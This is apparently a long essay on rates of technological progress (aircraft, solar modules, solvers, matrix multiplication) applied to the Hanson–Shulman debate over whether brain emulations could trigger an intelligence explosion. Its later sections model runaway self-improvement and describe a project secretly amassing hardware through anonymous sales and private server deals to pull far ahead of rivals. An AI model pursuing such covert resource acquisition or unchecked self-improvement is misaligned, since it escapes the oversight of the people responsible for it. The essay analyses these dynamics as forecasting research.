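The first powered aeroplanes flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903. A British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, reached 1,132 miles per hour in 1956, and an American SR-71 set a record of 2,193 in 1976. No crewed jet has officially beaten that record in the fifty years since.

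Airliner speeds levelled off sooner. The Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s cruised at around 200 miles per hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at well over 500. Today's long-distance airliners fly at about the same speed as the 707. Concorde carried passengers at more than twice the speed of sound from 1976, but only two airlines bought it, and they retired it in 2003 without a successor.

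Physics made this plateau likely. Drag rises steeply as a plane approaches the speed of sound, so supersonic flight takes much more fuel per passenger, and the sonic boom is loud enough that the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. Faster airliners were possible, as Concorde proved, but too few passengers would pay the extra cost.

Engineers kept improving what passengers and airlines would pay for. Anastasia Kharina and Daniel Rutherford estimate in *Fuel Efficiency Trends for New Commercial Jet Aircraft* (2015) that the average fuel consumption of new airliners fell by about 45 per cent between 1968 and 2014. That is only 1.3 per cent a year, but it continued through the decades when speed did not change. Similarly, a forecaster who measures only an em's speed might see a plateau just when its owners have decided that it is fast enough and started making it cheaper.

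### Solar modules

Solar modules are the standard example of a lasting price decline. In 2019 prices, a module cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, so the price halved roughly every five years. It fell by about 20 per cent with each doubling of total installed capacity, the same slope as the 80 per cent curve for aeroplanes. By 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around ten cents a watt.

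Solar panel prices barely fell between about 2004 and 2008 because demand had outrun the supply of purified silicon. They fell faster than before once new silicon plants opened, though many people might have taken the pause for the end of the decline.

In *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (2018), Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attribute about 60 per cent of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that created markets for solar power. Raising the share of sunlight that modules turn into electricity made the largest single contribution in the first two decades. Larger factories mattered more after 2001.

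Physics limits a conventional silicon cell to converting about 29 per cent of sunlight into electricity, and good commercial modules now convert well over 20 per cent. When costs began to fall, a module's output could rise only two- or threefold, so most of the several-hundred-fold saving had to come from using less material, wasting less of it and making modules in bigger plants. Demand and money determined how fast solar modules improved, and manufacturers kept finding more to improve because they replaced one silicon cell design with another.

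An em project would have some of these advantages. Buyers would want more ems as the price fell, and the project could lower the price by improving several separate things, from the neuron model to the chips. It would lack the long experience of thousands of firms unless it let others work on its software.

### The pace of progress after a jump

Hanson's prediction starts from a sudden success, so it matters what usually happens to the rate of progress after one. Researchers at AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 measures of technological progress in about 21 areas. They defined a jump as at least ten years of progress at the previous rate arriving at once. Twenty of the 38 measures had at least one. Katja Grace, who summarized the results in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 15 in which the rate of progress also changed sharply at some point. In 14 of those, at least one sharp change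 coincided with a jump. The table gives five of the changes the researchers describe.

| Measure | Event | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | Printing press | doubled every 104 years | doubled every 43 years |
| Brightest artificial light | Argon flash, 1943 | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
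| Land speed record | First jet-powered cars | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Warmest superconductor | Ceramic material, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |

Grace concludes that further fast progress is much more likely than usual after a jump, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the connection follows from the definition of a jump. If the airspeed record begins to rise by 129 miles per hour a year and the next record comes two years later, it will be 258 miles per hour higher. That gain would have taken sixteen years at the old pace, so it counts as a jump. A faster trend with gaps between its records therefore tends to produce a jump even when nothing sudden has happened.

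Korzekwa also gives a reason to expect real acceleration. The first version of a new technology is usually poor, because its builders concentrated on making it work at all. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, for example, took most of a day to carry a short message and failed after three weeks. Many easy improvements therefore remain, and people learn what to improve once they have a working example. This is close to Hanson's account of the first em. Korzekwa has not rigorously tested the four patterns he describes, and he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one is mostly wrong. He also gives computer hardware as a counterexample, since it has improved smoothly through several changes of underlying technology.

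The AI Impacts figures show that progress often speeds up, but to assess Hanson's claim we also need to know how long the faster pace lasts, which varies widely between cases. If the airspeed record had kept rising by 129 miles per hour a year, it would have passed 3,700 by 1976, well above the SR-71's 2,193. The land speed record rose from 601 miles per hour in November 1965 to 763 in October 1997, a gain of about 5 a year, and nobody has broken it since. The warmest superconductor at ordinary pressure went from about 30 kelvin to about 125 in two years, reached about 133 in 1993, and then barely moved for decades. These three cases look much like what Hanson expected of ems, although the land speed record may have stalled more because few people wanted to drive faster than because ideas ran short.

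In the other two cases the faster pace lasted. Light sources kept improving at an average of 90 per cent a year for 65 years, mostly because lasers took over from earlier methods. Book production grew at its new rate for centuries. Five cases are too few to estimate how often a burst of fast improvement fades, especially because they are the ones the researchers found worth describing.

The choice of what to measure affects all of this evidence. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in general. Korzekwa drew mainly on the same collection, which favours inventions with a clear measure of performance. Collections of cost data probably overrepresent steady improvement, because industries keep price series for products that sell for decades.

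Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. That was reasonable for testing forecasts of improvement, but treating the remaining 53 as typical leaves out a fifth of the cases. A technology whose makers gave up after two or three years would hardly have left enough data to be among the original 66.

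## What happened after the early gains in software and algorithms

A brain emulation would be a computer program, so the closest comparison is with other programs. Programmers can send a faster version of a program to every user at almost no cost, whereas manufacturers have to re-equip a factory to make a better solar cell. Because old versions of programs survive, researchers can also run software from 1990 and 2010 on the same computer, where any difference in speed comes from the software.

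The first working version of a program is often extremely wasteful. For *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on a computer with 18 processor cores. They started with a few lines of Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run, then improved the program step by step.

| Version | Seconds | Gain over the version before |
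|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | |
| Java | 2,373 | 10.8 |
| C | 543 | 4.4 |
| C, using all the cores | 69.8 | 7.8 |
| Work reordered to keep data in fast memory | 3.80 | 18.4 |
| Several numbers per instruction | 1.10 | 3.5 |
| Hand-picked instructions for that processor | 0.41 | 2.7 |

The last version is over 60,000 times as fast as the first, although both do the same arithmetic. The fourth of the six gains was the largest. The final program ran at about 40 per cent of the computer's maximum speed, so the programmers could calculate that more rewriting would make it at most two and a half times faster with this way of multiplying. The software for a first em would probably start well down this table, because teams that simulate brain tissue already write fast code for parallel machines.

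### Solvers for planning problems

The most careful long-term records of software improvement cover solvers, which are software that finds the cheapest plan within a set of limits. In a linear program, cost and resource use rise in proportion to the quantities in the plan, such as barrels of each grade of oil. A mixed-integer program also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft, which makes it much harder to solve.

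*A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes large, unexpected speedups in solving linear programs. George Dantzig invented the standard method, the simplex algorithm, in 1947. By the mid-1980s, people in the field generally thought that it would not get much faster. Narendra Karmarkar's rival method, published in 1984, stimulated work on both approaches, and between 1988 and 2004 better algorithms made one leading solver about 3,300 times faster. Computers became 1,600 times faster over the same period.

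In a later talk, *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2017) compared versions of the solver by running one production-planning problem with 401,640 constraints on a single computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version an hour and a half, and the 2003 version 59 seconds. But he chose this one problem for a talk, and the gain was thirteen times his own average.

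*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise for the next two decades. For each problem, it compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020, both on a modern computer. The table converts the gains in both records to yearly rates.

| Type of problem | Period | Gain from software | Gain per year |
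|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold | 66% |
| Linear (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 12% |
| Mixed-integer (Bixby) | 1991–2007 | 29,000-fold | 90% |
| Mixed-integer (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 22% |

Progress in linear programming did slow down. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard algorithms had hardly improved since 2004. The later test's comparison of old and new solvers leaves out few linear problems, because the old solvers could still handle 56 of the 60. The slowdown may not be permanent. None of the leading solvers used GPUs in 2020, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions their growing use for linear programs.

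For mixed-integer programs, much of the apparent slowdown comes from how the researchers counted. Koch and colleagues based their 50-fold figure only on problems that both generations of solver could finish within a day. The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems in the main modern collection, and the new ones typically solved those in under two minutes. Counting each failure as one day raises the gain on that collection to 335-fold, or 34 per cent a year. Bixby did include failures, counting each as the full time limit of a little over eight hours. His figures for a newer solver, Gurobi, show a 43-fold gain between 2009 and about 2017, which is at least 60 per cent a year. Progress therefore probably slowed after 2007, but it is unclear by how much.

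Bixby's figures vary with the test problems. In 2012 he put the gain from Gurobi's first version to its fifth at 16-fold, but in 2017 he put it at 9-fold. He also helped found companies that sell solvers. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the head of Gurobi designed and ran one widely used benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains, though the benchmark's time limit probably made the early solvers look better than they were.

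The largest single improvement in Bixby's record, more than tenfold, came in 1998. Mathematicians had been publishing better techniques for mixed-integer problems for about thirty years, and two research groups had added them to commercial solvers and shown that they worked. Yet the companies still sold software based on methods from the 1970s. The algorithms in commercial solvers had been on a plateau for over twenty years, and a shortage of ideas had little to do with it. Bixby thinks the success of the early solvers led to this stagnation. When his team finally built in as many of the published ideas as possible, solvers could handle many practical problems that specialists had thought out of reach.

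Koch and colleagues report signs of diminishing returns. Each new idea tends to help with a smaller share of problems than the one before. But they found that every new release brought significant gains, because developers kept adding techniques and some techniques made others more effective.

### Old programs on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared progress in software with progress in hardware. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The researchers took solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 and from 2016 to 2019 and ran them on computers from 1999 and 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver in each group solved.

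| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 73 | 106 |
| 2019 computer | 93 | 195 |

New software on the old computer did slightly better than old software on the new one. Twenty years of better hardware helped the oldest solver, Grasp, solve only three more problems. That may be because the search can grow exponentially with the size of a formula, so a much faster computer can handle only slightly larger formulas. Combining new software with new hardware added 122 solved problems, more than twice the sum of their separate gains, partly because programmers design solvers for the computers of their own time. The problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012, which probably favours the newer solvers.

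All the solvers in the test learn from dead ends, an approach that became dominant in the late 1990s. The gains therefore came from two decades of refining that approach after its most dramatic early success.

Chess programs have improved in a similar way. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer with specialized chips, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the free program Stockfish could by then play at that level on a desktop computer from 1994. It estimated that better chess software was worth about a hundredfold increase in computing power, which would be roughly 20 per cent a year since Deep Blue. Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, and its developers had been refining it for over a decade. Later in 2020, they replaced its hand-written formula for judging positions with a small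 neural network, an idea that Yu Nasu had introduced for Japanese chess two years earlier. On equal hardware, the new version won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost.

Compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a processor, have improved far more slowly than solvers. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that 36 years of compiler research had made typical programs about four times faster, or 4 per cent a year. His calculation was deliberately rough, but Koch and colleagues also found that newer compilers seemed to make little difference to solvers. A compiler has to preserve exactly what a program does, while a solver's designer may use any method that gives the right answer.

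Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from software were typically 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. The software gains were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over several years. But the six areas she studied, like the collections of cost data for manufactured goods, probably overrepresent steady improvement.

### Most algorithms improve little or in jumps

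Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) is a broader survey with less encouraging results. It uses 57 textbooks and over 1,100 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of methods for solving the same problem exactly. Sherry and Thompson counted a new method as an improvement only if it made the number of steps grow more slowly as the problem gets larger. For example, bubble sort can need about half a trillion comparisons to put a million names in order, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. Merge sort needs about 20 million, because the number grows only slightly faster than the list's length.

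On average, an algorithm family had fewer than one and a half improvements after its first algorithm. Nearly half the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average. Most of these fast-improving families started with algorithms whose work grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and later got much better ones. For example, finding the best binary search tree, a structure for looking up data, took exponential time until 1971. Two improvements that year made it practical for large collections, and the survey lists no better exact method since.

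The median algorithm family improved faster on larger problems, by 6 per cent a year for problems with a thousand items, 15 per cent for a million and 28 per cent for a billion. Hardware improved fairly smoothly over the same decades, but algorithms improved in large, infrequent jumps.

Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 per cent of the algorithm families already known, and slowed in later decades. Sherry and Thompson give several possible reasons. Some algorithms were already as good as mathematics allows, the easy discoveries may have run out, and researchers may have turned to approximate methods. Their data don't show which of these explains the slowdown, so it is only weak evidence of diminishing returns. Their measure also misses most of the gains in the solver records, since a program that becomes a thousand times faster at every problem size counts as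 no improvement.

### Matrix multiplication

Progress in multiplying matrices, the square tables of numbers in the Python example, has a long history of both jumps and stagnation. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows and columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each table into four blocks and found a way to multiply them with seven block multiplications instead of eight, though it requires some extra additions. A program can multiply the blocks themselves in the same way. For tables with 1,024 rows, it can repeat the division until it has done it ten times in all, which reduces the multiplications from 8¹⁰, about 1.07 billion, to 7¹⁰, about 282 million. In general, the work grows as n^2.81. Mathematicians call the lowest power that any method can approach the exponent of matrix multiplication.

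The table shows how the best known exponent fell, and how much each step would save for tables with a million rows if only the exponent mattered.

| Date | Best known exponent | Factor saved since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 14 |
| 1990 | 2.376 | 390 |
| August 2026 | 2.371 | 1.06 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 5.3 |

For 36 years after 1990, researchers refined essentially the same method, and their combined work would have saved 6 per cent. The last refinement, in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), used a Google coding agent to search for better settings and lowered the matrix multiplication exponent by less than 0.0002. Two months later, OpenAI published a method, found by its AI, that lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. According to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased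 internal model wrote the paper.

The new method starts from polynomials, expressions such as 2 + 3z + z², which computers store as lists of coefficients. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a simpler version of it. Suppose a program has to multiply one polynomial, A, by many others, P₁, P₂ and so on. It first forms c differences, P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, and multiplies each by A. When it shifts the results by the right number of places and adds them, everything in the middle cancels, which leaves

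AP₁ − z^c × AP_(c+1)

If c is large enough, these two products occupy separate parts of the list. The program can read off the first and then work out all the others, so it gets c + 1 products from c multiplications. There is also an unused gap between the two, and part of one more product fits into it. The gain is therefore c + 2 results for c multiplications, at the cost of slightly longer polynomials. Pass repeats this in many variables and converts the result into a method for matrices, whose exponent can come as close as desired to

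3/2 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 this is 2.367, just below the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and with c = 1,000 it is 2.251. Each tenfold increase in c closes about nine-tenths of the remaining gap to 2.25, so the approach cannot go below that value.

Many researchers had expected the true exponent to be 2, the lowest possible value, because any method has to write down n² answers. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." But on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the argument. If a method with a lower exponent existed, mathematicians could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words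 in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate result allows. OpenAI wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof and confirmed it with two separate checking programs, as reported in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

In early 2026, a forecaster could have defended two opposite predictions, both of which were wrong. One was that the exponent could not fall much below 2.37, because it had been stuck near there for so long. The other was that it could reach 2, the value most experts favoured. In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall had proved that a broad class of refinements of the 1990 method could never bring the exponent below about 2.308, but this did not show whether a better approach existed. The November proof covers every possible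 method, and people rarely have that kind of knowledge about a technology.

Outside researchers explained and simplified the breakthrough within weeks. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) appeared on 27 October, and Pass's paper followed three days later. Pass relies on several techniques that specialists had known since around 1980. This suggests that the field had lacked an idea rather than advanced mathematical tools.

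### A better exponent and a faster program

The new method will not speed up real programs. An exponent describes how work grows, but the total also depends on a constant multiplier, and Pass calls the constants in his method enormous. If, for illustration, the new method took 10¹² × n^2.25 steps and the ordinary one took 2n³, the new one would be faster only for tables with more than about 4 × 10¹⁵ rows, which no computer could store. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working program based on the 1990 method or its successors. They found that matrix multiplication is unusual, since in most families of algorithms where they could count the steps, the versions whose work grew more slowly did not have larger constants.

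Practical programs for multiplying matrices mostly use the ordinary method, and sometimes Strassen's. Rewriting the Python program left the exponent at 3, but it helped anyone multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows far more than every theoretical advance since 1969.

### How closely an em would resemble these programs

An em project could expect very little from algorithms that scale better with problem size. A brain has a fixed number of synapses, and the computing needed to emulate it is already roughly proportional to the number of synapses and spikes. The algorithm families that improved most in Sherry and Thompson's study did so because their first algorithms scaled very badly, which isn't true of emulation. The savings would have to come from doing less work per synapse or simulating less detail, so the solver records and the Python example are better guides.

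Brain emulation could well see a jump like the one in 1998. A team racing to produce the first em would leave many published techniques unused. Once the em worked, the team could add those techniques together and quickly improve it by a large factor. It would then take years for as many unused techniques to accumulate again.

According to Koch and colleagues, a new algorithm usually first makes a single problem solvable, and better software and hardware then steadily speed up the solution until the problem counts as easy. After that, almost all further gains come from hardware. An em is more like one problem than like a library of hundreds, where new techniques can keep helping with some of the problems. This favours Hanson's prediction. However, solver developers lose interest in a problem once it takes a second to solve, whereas they would keep working on an em that occupied thousands of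 chips for as long as it was expensive.

Solvers have two advantages that an em would lack. Anyone can check a proposed answer to a SAT problem almost instantly by putting the values into the formula, whereas testing whether an em still has its memories and judgement could take months. Designers of solvers can also replace the whole method, as Karmarkar did, while an em's programmers can only replace parts whose inner details turn out not to matter. If most details do matter, they would be closer to the position of compiler writers, and it would be more realistic to expect gains of 4 per cent a year than 66 per cent.

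## What changes when the emulations do the research

Unlike a faster solver, a cheaper em could join the team that makes ems cheaper. Carl Shulman based his reply to Hanson on this difference. His post "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, starts from Hanson's prediction that a project will sell ems once one costs less to run than a skilled person's wages. The engineers who improve ems are skilled people too, so once an emulated engineer is cheaper than a human one, the project no longer needs to recruit. It can run one em fast enough to master an unfamiliar field quickly, and then copy it. Shulman argued that from then on, the research is limited by computing hardware rather than by the supply of experts.

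The project might use up many of Hanson's easy savings before it gets that far. The example em needed 20,000 chips to run at human speed. If a chip rented for $2 an hour, an hour of the em's thought would cost $40,000, compared with perhaps $100 for a human engineer. Better software and cheaper chips would have to cut the cost 400-fold before Shulman's feedback started, and people would do most of that work. But Shulman argues that a few thousand people of mixed ability would still be making substantial progress when they reached the threshold, so he expects a far larger and better workforce to make much more.

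### Knowledge, hardware and efficiency

Shulman's model has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the em's design. The hardware, h, is the amount of computing the project owns. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e

which is simply the number of researchers at work. Shulman held h fixed in the short run and did not say how e depends on s. The simplest assumption that allows for diminishing returns is e = s^r. Here r is the returns parameter, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

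Suppose 10,000 researcher-years of work produced the first em that is cheaper than an engineer, and the project can run 10,000 copies of it. If we count research in units of 10,000 researcher-years and time in years, then s, h and e all start at 1. The equation has a simple solution for each of three values of r:

- r = 0.5 gives e = 1 + t/2, which is linear growth;
- r = 1 gives e = 2.718^t, which is exponential growth;
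- r = 1.5 gives e = 1/(1 − t/2)³, which becomes infinite at t = 2.

| Years | Efficiency, r = 0.5 | Efficiency, r = 1 | Efficiency, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 64 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 6.7 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | infinite |

The threshold is at r = 1 because each doubling of knowledge takes twice as much research as the one before, while the number of researchers grows by a factor of 2^r. With r = 0.5, the number of researchers grows only 1.41-fold, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. With r = 1.5, it grows 2.83-fold, and each doubling takes 0.71 times as long. The first doubling then takes seven months, the second five and the third three and a half, and all the later ones fit into the rest of the two years.

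Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, so an equation that gives an infinite value at some date must fail by then. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who use such equations think some effect they have left out will take over before that date.

### When researchers get in each other's way

Ten thousand ems would sometimes duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results, and the parallel penalty, λ, allows for this. The equation becomes ds/dt = (h × e)^λ, where s now counts only the research that remains after duplication, and an explosion requires λr to be greater than 1. With r = 1.5 and λ = 0.8, λr is 1.2 and efficiency still becomes infinite, but after five years instead of two. With λ = 0.5, λr is 0.75 and there is no explosion. Efficiency after two years is about 11 times its starting value and grows by a smaller percentage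 each year.

Other writers include the penalty for duplicated work in r. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines r as λ/β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. An r of 1.2 under this definition already allows for duplicated work, whereas the r in Shulman's model corresponds to 1/β and does not. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also places the threshold at 1 and adds that progress accelerates only while r stays above it. People have tried to measure r in several fields, but the results are very uncertain.

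Tadepalli (2026) adds a second condition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He divides AI research into tasks that AI can perform and tasks that only people can, and proves that cheaper AI labour is not enough for an explosion. The share of human-only tasks also has to shrink fast enough, or the people doing them become a bottleneck. Ems would mostly avoid this problem, because a faithful copy of a researcher can do whatever the researcher did at a desk. Laboratory and factory work would remain a constraint, because running more ems is not enough to speed it up.

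Chan and colleagues also list computing for experiments among the frictions. An em project would have to share its hardware between ems that do research and ems that serve as test subjects. If tests took half of the machines, there would be half as many researchers. But any reduction in the computing an em needs would apply to test subjects too, so tests need not take a growing share of the hardware. This may not hold for AI research, since Chan and colleagues think its experiments might have to grow along with the models.

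### A burst that ends

The solutions so far let efficiency rise forever, but any approach to emulation has a maximum efficiency. Suppose that r is 1.5, there is no parallel penalty, and efficiency cannot exceed 1,000 times its starting value.

| Years | Efficiency | Ems at work | Researcher-years done since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| 1.5 | 64 | 640,000 | 150,000 |
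| 1.8 | 1,000 | 10 million | 990,000 |
| 2.8 | 1,000 | 10 million | 11 million |

The first five doublings of efficiency take 16 months and the next five take 5 months, so improvement is fastest just before it stops after the tenth doubling. In the following year the ems do ten times as much research as in those 21 months, but they don't become any more efficient. Hanson and Shulman would both be partly right. The efficiency gains run out, as Hanson predicted, but by then the project has the thousandfold larger research force that Shulman predicted, and can use it for something else.

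A real project would probably slow down less abruptly. Ord subtracts a term from the growth rate that is negligible at first and cancels the growth at the ceiling, so the curve bends gradually. He also considers a limit that would take effect earlier, a minimum "generation time". This is the length of one round of feedback, in which researchers find an improvement, test it and put it into use. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, efficiency can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain from each round, because only a finite number of rounds fit into that time.

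For ems, the ten-week test for memory damage could easily set the minimum length of a round, because making an em more efficient does not shorten the test. If each ten-week round doubled efficiency, the thousandfold gain would take ten rounds, or nearly two years. Ord thinks a similar sequence is plausible for AI: growth speeds up while the rounds get shorter, continues exponentially once they cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off.

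Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If all of them had appeared at once, with the same average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky warns against arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, but the same arithmetic applies to any feedback. Growth sustains itself when each step leads on average to more than one further step, and its speed depends on how long each step takes.

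### What more hardware does

Shulman emphasized hardware. He wrote that steady doubling would require efficiency to depend on knowledge in a very specific way, different for each amount of hardware. With ten times as much hardware, he expected "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". Diminishing returns might cancel each gain when there was little hardware, but positive feedback would outweigh them when there was a lot.

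In the simple form of his model this isn't quite right, because h only changes the timing. Ten times the hardware makes everything happen ten times as fast. With r = 1, efficiency doubles every 25 days instead of every eight months. With r = 1.5, it becomes infinite after ten weeks instead of two years. With r = 0.5, growth is steeper but still linear. Buying more computers therefore can't lift a project above the threshold, and a project already above it would eventually reach an explosion even with very few.

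How soon the gains arrive could matter more than the shape of the curve, though. Shulman imagined a government handing over a large part of a country's server farms, enough to run many millions of ems. With r = 0.5 and hardware for ten million ems, efficiency rises 1,000-fold in two years. This isn't technically an explosion, because the yearly percentage gain keeps shrinking, but the distinction would hardly matter to people outside the project. The result depends heavily on how well the ems can work in parallel. With λ = 0.5, the same hardware brings only a 13-fold gain in those two years.

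Hardware has another effect if people also keep doing research. Suppose the model includes 10,000 human researchers, so that ds/dt = 1 + h × e, and that r is again 1.5 with no parallel penalty.

| Ems the project can run at first | Years until ems do half the research | Years until efficiency becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 | 241 |
| 100 | 15 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.7 |
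| 100,000 | 0 | 0.2 |

With ten ems, people do nearly all the work for decades, and an observer would see ordinary research getting gradually harder. The model comes closest here to Shulman's claim that diminishing returns cancel the gains when hardware is scarce. The returns also matter in the middle rows. With r = 0.5, a project that starts with 1,000 ems needs 60 years, rather than 2.5, before the ems do half the research.

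Shulman thought a private project could get the hardware too. Its ems could make music, books and computer games and sell them anonymously online, or the project could approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with server farms. Hanson had argued that buyers and regulators might take months or years to accept ems, but neither plan requires that acceptance.

### Competition and leaks

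Hanson first answered that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. A project with a profitable product becomes rich, but wealth does not by itself make anyone better at finding the next improvement, and rivals with money can invest in research too. The project's own emulations aren't free either, because each hour an emulation spends on research is an hour the project could have sold. Shulman replied that only the first project would know how to make an affordable emulation, so it would get far more research for its money than anyone else. Selling emulations early would risk leaking that knowledge.

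Hanson is right about the cost of an em's time, but this matters only if other people can rent ems at a similar price. Shulman's argument holds until the first sale, when every rival becomes able to hire emulated engineers. The dispute is mostly about who would do the research and keep the profits, and both men could accept that cheap ems would speed up the research.

Hanson also expected competition to keep the projects close together. He thought that there were few ways to emulate a brain and that news of a success would attract enormous investment, so the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead. The value of a year's lead depends heavily on r. If two identical projects start a year apart and keep their work secret, then after 1.8 years the leader is 1.4 times as efficient as its rival when r is 0.5, 2.7 times when r is 1, and over 200 times when r is 1.5. In the last case, with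 a ceiling at 1,000, the rival catches up a year later.

Leaks would shrink such leads, but they would also make an explosion more likely. If ten projects with equal hardware share every improvement, they advance like one project with ten times the hardware. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model, of AI companies, and similarly concludes that shared improvements can make a whole field self-amplifying even when no single organization is. Hanson's point about leaks is therefore a good argument against one project taking over the world, but it does little to rule out rapid growth.

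Hanson later made a longer case against a small team suddenly overtaking everyone else. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes fifteen of his reasons, including that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and that brains depend more on many capable details than on their overall design. When a commenter objected that the studies Hanson cites support such claims less strongly than he suggests, Muehlhauser agreed. Most of the fifteen reasons concern a brilliant new AI design, but Shulman's project needs only the ability to copy competent engineers.

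Hanson predicts that the economy would settle into a new, steady growth rate. With fixed hardware, this would require λr to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence, but with growing hardware λr only has to be below 1. If λr is 0.5 and hardware doubles every two years, efficiency eventually doubles every two years as well, and the number of ems doubles every year. If λr is 0.8, efficiency eventually grows at four times the rate of hardware. Hanson's steady rate is therefore a natural outcome as long as hardware keeps growing at a steady percentage rate and efficiency has not reached its limit.

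### Whether recalcitrance has to stay low

Bostrom's argument for a fast transition relies on growing effort. Once a machine reaches human level, people invest more in it, and then the machine does more and more of the work itself. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* restates the argument in steps. Around human level, recalcitrance falls or holds steady while effort rises. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance stays high until "crossover", the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Effort then grows with the system's ability, and recalcitrance does not grow much before superintelligence, so the whole transition takes between minutes and years.

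Grace thought the weakest step was the claim that a high ratio either causes explosive growth directly or means that crossover is near. In her example, if Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, making search 10 per cent faster saves 0.05 per cent of their time, so the company's next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. Products rarely do much of the work of improving themselves, but an em can replace the engineer entirely. In the table with human researchers, crossover comes when ems do half the work, and a project with as many ems as people at the outset starts at crossover.

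The premise about recalcitrance depends on how one measures gains in efficiency. The next table shows the research needed, in units of 10,000 researcher-years, for three successive equal steps in efficiency (from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4) and for three successive doublings (from 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8).

| r | Three equal steps | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 12, 48 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
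| 1.5 | 0.59, 0.49, 0.44 | 0.59, 0.93, 1.48 |

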